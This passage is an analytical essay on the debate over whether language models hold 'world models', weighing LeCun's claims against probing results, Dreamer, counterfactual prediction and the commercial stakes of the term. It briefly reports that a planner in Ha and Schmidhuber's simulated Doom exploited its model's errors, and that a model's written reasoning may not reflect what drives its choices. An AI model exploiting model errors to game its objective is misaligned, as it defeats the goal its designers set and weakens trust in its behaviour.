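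LeCun also argues that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. The model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two million bytes a second the optic nerves have carried about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes in that time. But he defends abstract prediction by arguing that a good predictor should discard most of what a camera records, so bytes are a poor measure of how much the child or the model has learned about the world.

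Several of his claims say that systems can't do something, and these need checking one at a time:

- In the slides he grants that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so he isn't claiming general incompetence.
- In Seoul in October, as The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports, he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can and that no car is fully autonomous. This is evidence that the physical world is hard for machines. It shows little about what a language model's activations contain, because a robot can fail for many other reasons.
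- In the slides he writes that learning by generating data "does not work" for images and video. That is too strong. Dreamer 4 learned to generate Minecraft video well enough for a policy to improve by practising inside it.
- The claim that agents can't predict the results of their actions is harder to check. In two 2026 studies, language models gained little from a perfect simulator and lost most of their games of FLUX. Neither result measures how well a model predicts the outcome of one action when someone asks, and newer models may do better on both.

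A disagreement can also depend on what "language model" means. LeCun tells Manyika that in some systems the model produces many candidate answers and another network picks the best. He counts this as search and says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs". His argument is therefore strongest against pure LLMs, and many current products are no longer that kind of system.

### What is left of the exchange

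People who disagree with LeCun cite decoded states, such as the coordinates of places in Llama 2, the Othello board and the Manhattan intersections. Without the term "world model", LeCun's claim is roughly that a language model doesn't choose its next word or action by predicting the states that the alternatives would lead to. His opponents claim that simple functions can read states of the world from a network's activations, and that in some networks those states affect the output. Both claims could be true of the same network, so the disagreement over whether a decoded map counts as a world model is only about words.

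His exclusion of generative models is also a disagreement only about words. By his list, a language model can't be a world model because it generates tokens, whatever researchers find inside it. The other side claims only that it *contains* one, and a network that outputs words could still predict abstract states somewhere in its layers.

Some questions survive, and each has a test.

| Question, without the disputed term | Test |
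|---|---|
| Does a language model predict the state that a possible action would lead to? | In a game described in words, try to read the outcomes of several legal moves from the activations before the model picks one, including moves it then rejects. |
| Does the prediction affect its choice? | Overwrite the predicted outcome of the chosen move with a bad one. The model should switch moves more often than after a random edit of the same size. |
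| Do agents that generate and compare candidates foresee more than those that don't? | Have a coding agent state which files a command will change before it runs the command, with and without the search step. |
| Does text leave out physical facts that video supplies? | Train two models that differ only in whether they also get video, and test both on facts that people seldom write down. |

The evidence on the first question is limited. The street tests on the taxi network suggest that next-token training can produce something like a transition model. For language models, Sion's failed probe for unchosen routes leaves the question open.

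The second test matters because current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning may describe an action's outcome. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of such written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right. A correct written forecast therefore doesn't show that the model used it to choose an action.

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if trained until the heat death of the universe, as Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. This claim can't be fully tested as it stands, because no number of failures could confirm it, though a success could refute it. It also doesn't cover the many current chatbots that developers train on images as well as text.

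### Is a state without transitions enough?

Li and colleagues deliberately left the simulation of actions out of their definition, whereas LeCun makes it the core of his. If they spoke only of "state records" and "transition models", they would probably agree about most networks. The coordinates in Llama 2 are at best a state record, because nothing in that experiment moves, while Dreamer has a transition model. Both sides could accept these descriptions without deciding which one counts as a world model.

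The distinction between a state record and a transition model is less clear for a network that follows a sequence. To keep its record of the room correct after every move, the network has to either update the last room, which is a transition, or work out the current room from the whole string. The two still differ on moves the walker doesn't make. After RR, a bare state record gives only room C, while a transition model also gives the room the next move would lead to, B for L and D for R.

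But a probe that outputs "D" for the untaken move R would be weak evidence, because the probe itself could have learned that R leads from C to D. The tests on the taxi network's streets avoided this problem, but they only work in a world with more than four places.

Two factual questions underlie the disagreement. The first is whether a good state record is enough for planning or coping with change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's experiment with noisy predictions suggests that it isn't. The second is whether training that produces a good state record usually produces a good transition model as well. Researchers could answer this by measuring both in many networks trained in different ways.

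LeCun himself writes in his slides that V-JEPA, which learned from video with no record of anyone's actions, "has learned some level of common sense", and he cites a paper whose title describes such training as producing an "understanding" of intuitive physics. Someone who accepts this can't dismiss a language model merely because it has no input for actions. But V-JEPA still differs in a relevant way from a static map of place names, because it predicts missing parts of a changing scene.

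The same argument about where to draw the line recurs among transition models. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a November preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku about a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. If the boat heads north for an hour at 6 km/h and ends up 6 km north and 2 km east of its start, the current carried it 2 km east. Had it headed east in the same current, it would have ended up 8 km east. A model trained on many trips, half with a 2 km/h current to the east and half with one to the west, would predict 6 km for the eastward trip, the average of the two outcomes.

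Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku prove that a model trained only on what actually happened doesn't by itself have enough information to answer such questions, however much data it gets. They instead combine the observed outcome with the model's predictions for the different actions, as in the calculation above. This works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions. In four physics simulators, it raised the *R*² of the counterfactual predictions from 0.38–0.46 to 0.86–0.96 without further training.

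Even "causal model", the phrase LeCun uses to explain "world model", could refer to Pearl's level of intervention or his counterfactual level. A critic who insisted on the counterfactual level would reject many systems that meet LeCun's definition.

### Three verdicts on the dispute

The disagreement between Li and colleagues and researchers in reinforcement learning is mostly about words, but the one between LeCun and his opponents is not if they would bet differently on the tests in the table. The argument for calling the whole debate verbal is that the parties have published different definitions and seldom deny each other's results. The philosopher Viktoria Knoll illustrates such disputes with the word "billion". If one speaker means a thousand million and the other a million million, they only appear to disagree about a number. Similarly, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in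 IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI "has been using world models since the 1950s". That is true if the term covers any program's model of its environment, and it doesn't contradict anyone who uses the term for something a network learns from video.

Others could reply that choosing a definition is itself a discovery, because one of the rival concepts explains more than the others. Chalmers accepts that this sometimes happens. Mathematicians made real progress when they found the right definition of a limit, because the concept helped to characterise continuous functions, derivatives and much else. A supporter of LeCun could claim the same for transition models, arguing that they explain planning, coping with change and success in unfamiliar situations, and that they can't exist without some record of the state.

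So far, the evidence doesn't support a single notion of a world model. MuZero plans well with a transition model that need not resemble the board. The Othello network finds legal moves using a representation of the board that it probably doesn't update move by move. In the taxi networks, the scores for the map, position tracking and coping with detours don't rise and fall together. Chalmers expects most disputed terms to cover several useful concepts that serve different purposes. The case for a single explanatory notion would be stronger if one measure predicted success on all the other tests across many networks.

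The evidence best fits the view that the debate is partly about words and partly about facts. Millière and Buckner's discussion shows how to separate the two. They define a world model minimally, as a representation of things, relations or processes in a system's environment that preserves their structure and affects the system's behaviour. They think the Othello network meets this definition, then ask whether a stricter one should also require global coherence or the ability to try out possible futures "offline". They know of no evidence that the network tries out futures in this way.

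On global coherence, they contrast a single consistent algorithm with a "bag of heuristics", and cite Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper among the evidence that the Othello network uses a bag of heuristics. Yet in that paper, the network trained on random games passed the coherence tests almost perfectly. The findings are compatible because many local rules can together produce consistent outputs. "Coherent", like "world model", therefore needs to be split into two terms, one for consistent outputs and another for a single mechanism.

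### Would a world model amount to understanding?

Much of the heat in the debate comes from the further claim that a network with a world model understands the world. Mitchell calls "understanding" ill-defined but thinks one key to human understanding is mental models that are compressed, capture causes and can be run as simulations. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, goes further. According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese version of an English feature, he holds that a system that can represent the rules of how the world works is very close to general intelligence, because that ability is understanding.

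Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, question whether the idea of a world model captures human-level understanding. They chose case studies from the philosophy of science where the difference between having a world model and human understanding is especially clear. They accept that these cases reflect particular views of understanding rather than a universal definition.

In the ring of four rooms, a perfect transition model gives the right room after any string of moves, so it never puts a walker who starts in A back there after an odd number of moves. Someone who notices that every move takes the walker from A or C to B or D, or the reverse, can also explain why that never happens. The transition model doesn't contain this explanation. The model understands the ring if understanding means correct prediction, but may not if understanding also requires grasping why.

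If the parties stop using the word "understand", they can ask whether a system finds such general reasons, states them when asked, and uses them to answer questions faster than by simulating each move. A language model might do some of these things, while a robot's transition model might do none of them, even though it predicts movement far better.

蒋 reports that Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum both think human intelligence involves more than predicting the world. Mitchell points to metacognition, the ability to know what one doesn't know. Tenenbaum adds that people switch between many world models depending on the task, which makes "Does it have a world model?" a doubtful question to ask even about a person.

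### What hangs on the word

Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question for a philosopher who can distinguish the word's senses, but the answer changes how people judge the act. The meaning of a word can also decide how a contract or law applies. Calling something a "world model" now has similar consequences.

Companies have a financial interest in how "world model" is defined. World Labs raised 230 million dollars in 2024, and LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised more than a billion in 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told a Paris audience in July that language models won't lead to real intelligence. His slides say that AMI Labs aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". A definition that excludes language models and video generators helps his company, and a looser one helps its competitors.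 These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to ask each side to state its claim without the term "world model".

LeCun said in Seoul that without the ability to predict consequences, nobody can make sure that a system will act properly or safely. Quanta Magazine reports that he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio all think world models are essential for AI that is smart, scientific and safe. Their agreement may be partly verbal, since Hassabis's company calls its video simulator Genie 3 a world model, while LeCun doesn't count video generators as world models.

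A looser definition can borrow the prestige of a stricter one through an argument like this:

- Agents with a world model can foresee the results of their actions.
- Researchers have found a world model in this language model.
- So this language model can foresee the results of its actions.

The argument looks valid, but its first premise is about transition models (world models₂), and the second may rest on a probe that found a map (a world model₁). If so, the conclusion doesn't follow. Even a real transition model wouldn't guarantee safety, because a planner can exploit the model's errors, as the controller did in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated Doom.

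Announcements can blur the senses of "world model" without making any such argument. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a system that, given a scene and a written action, produces a video of what may happen next. It attributes this to the model's "understanding of the laws governing physics, time and space", and adds that such simulation lets AI agents learn and plan. The system may well be a world model in the sense its developers defended in 2025, because it responds to actions. But the benchmarks WAM lists measure qualities such as physical consistency and the persistence of objects. They don't show that the system helped an agent plan better or that it understands physical laws.

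According to 蒋, Mitchell worries that "world model" could become a catch-all label for whatever separates today's AI from general intelligence. A label like that makes any funding pitch sound plausible, because listeners can take it to mean whichever missing ability seems most important to them.

Denials can also claim too much. Brown University's summary of LeCun's lecture says that modern AI systems have "no concept of what the world is". If language models don't plan by predicting states, they lack world models in his sense, but they could still contain information about the layout of the world, and the decoded coordinates are evidence that they do. For a customer deciding whether to let an agent run commands on a company's files, the narrower question is how often the agent correctly predicts what a command will delete before running it.
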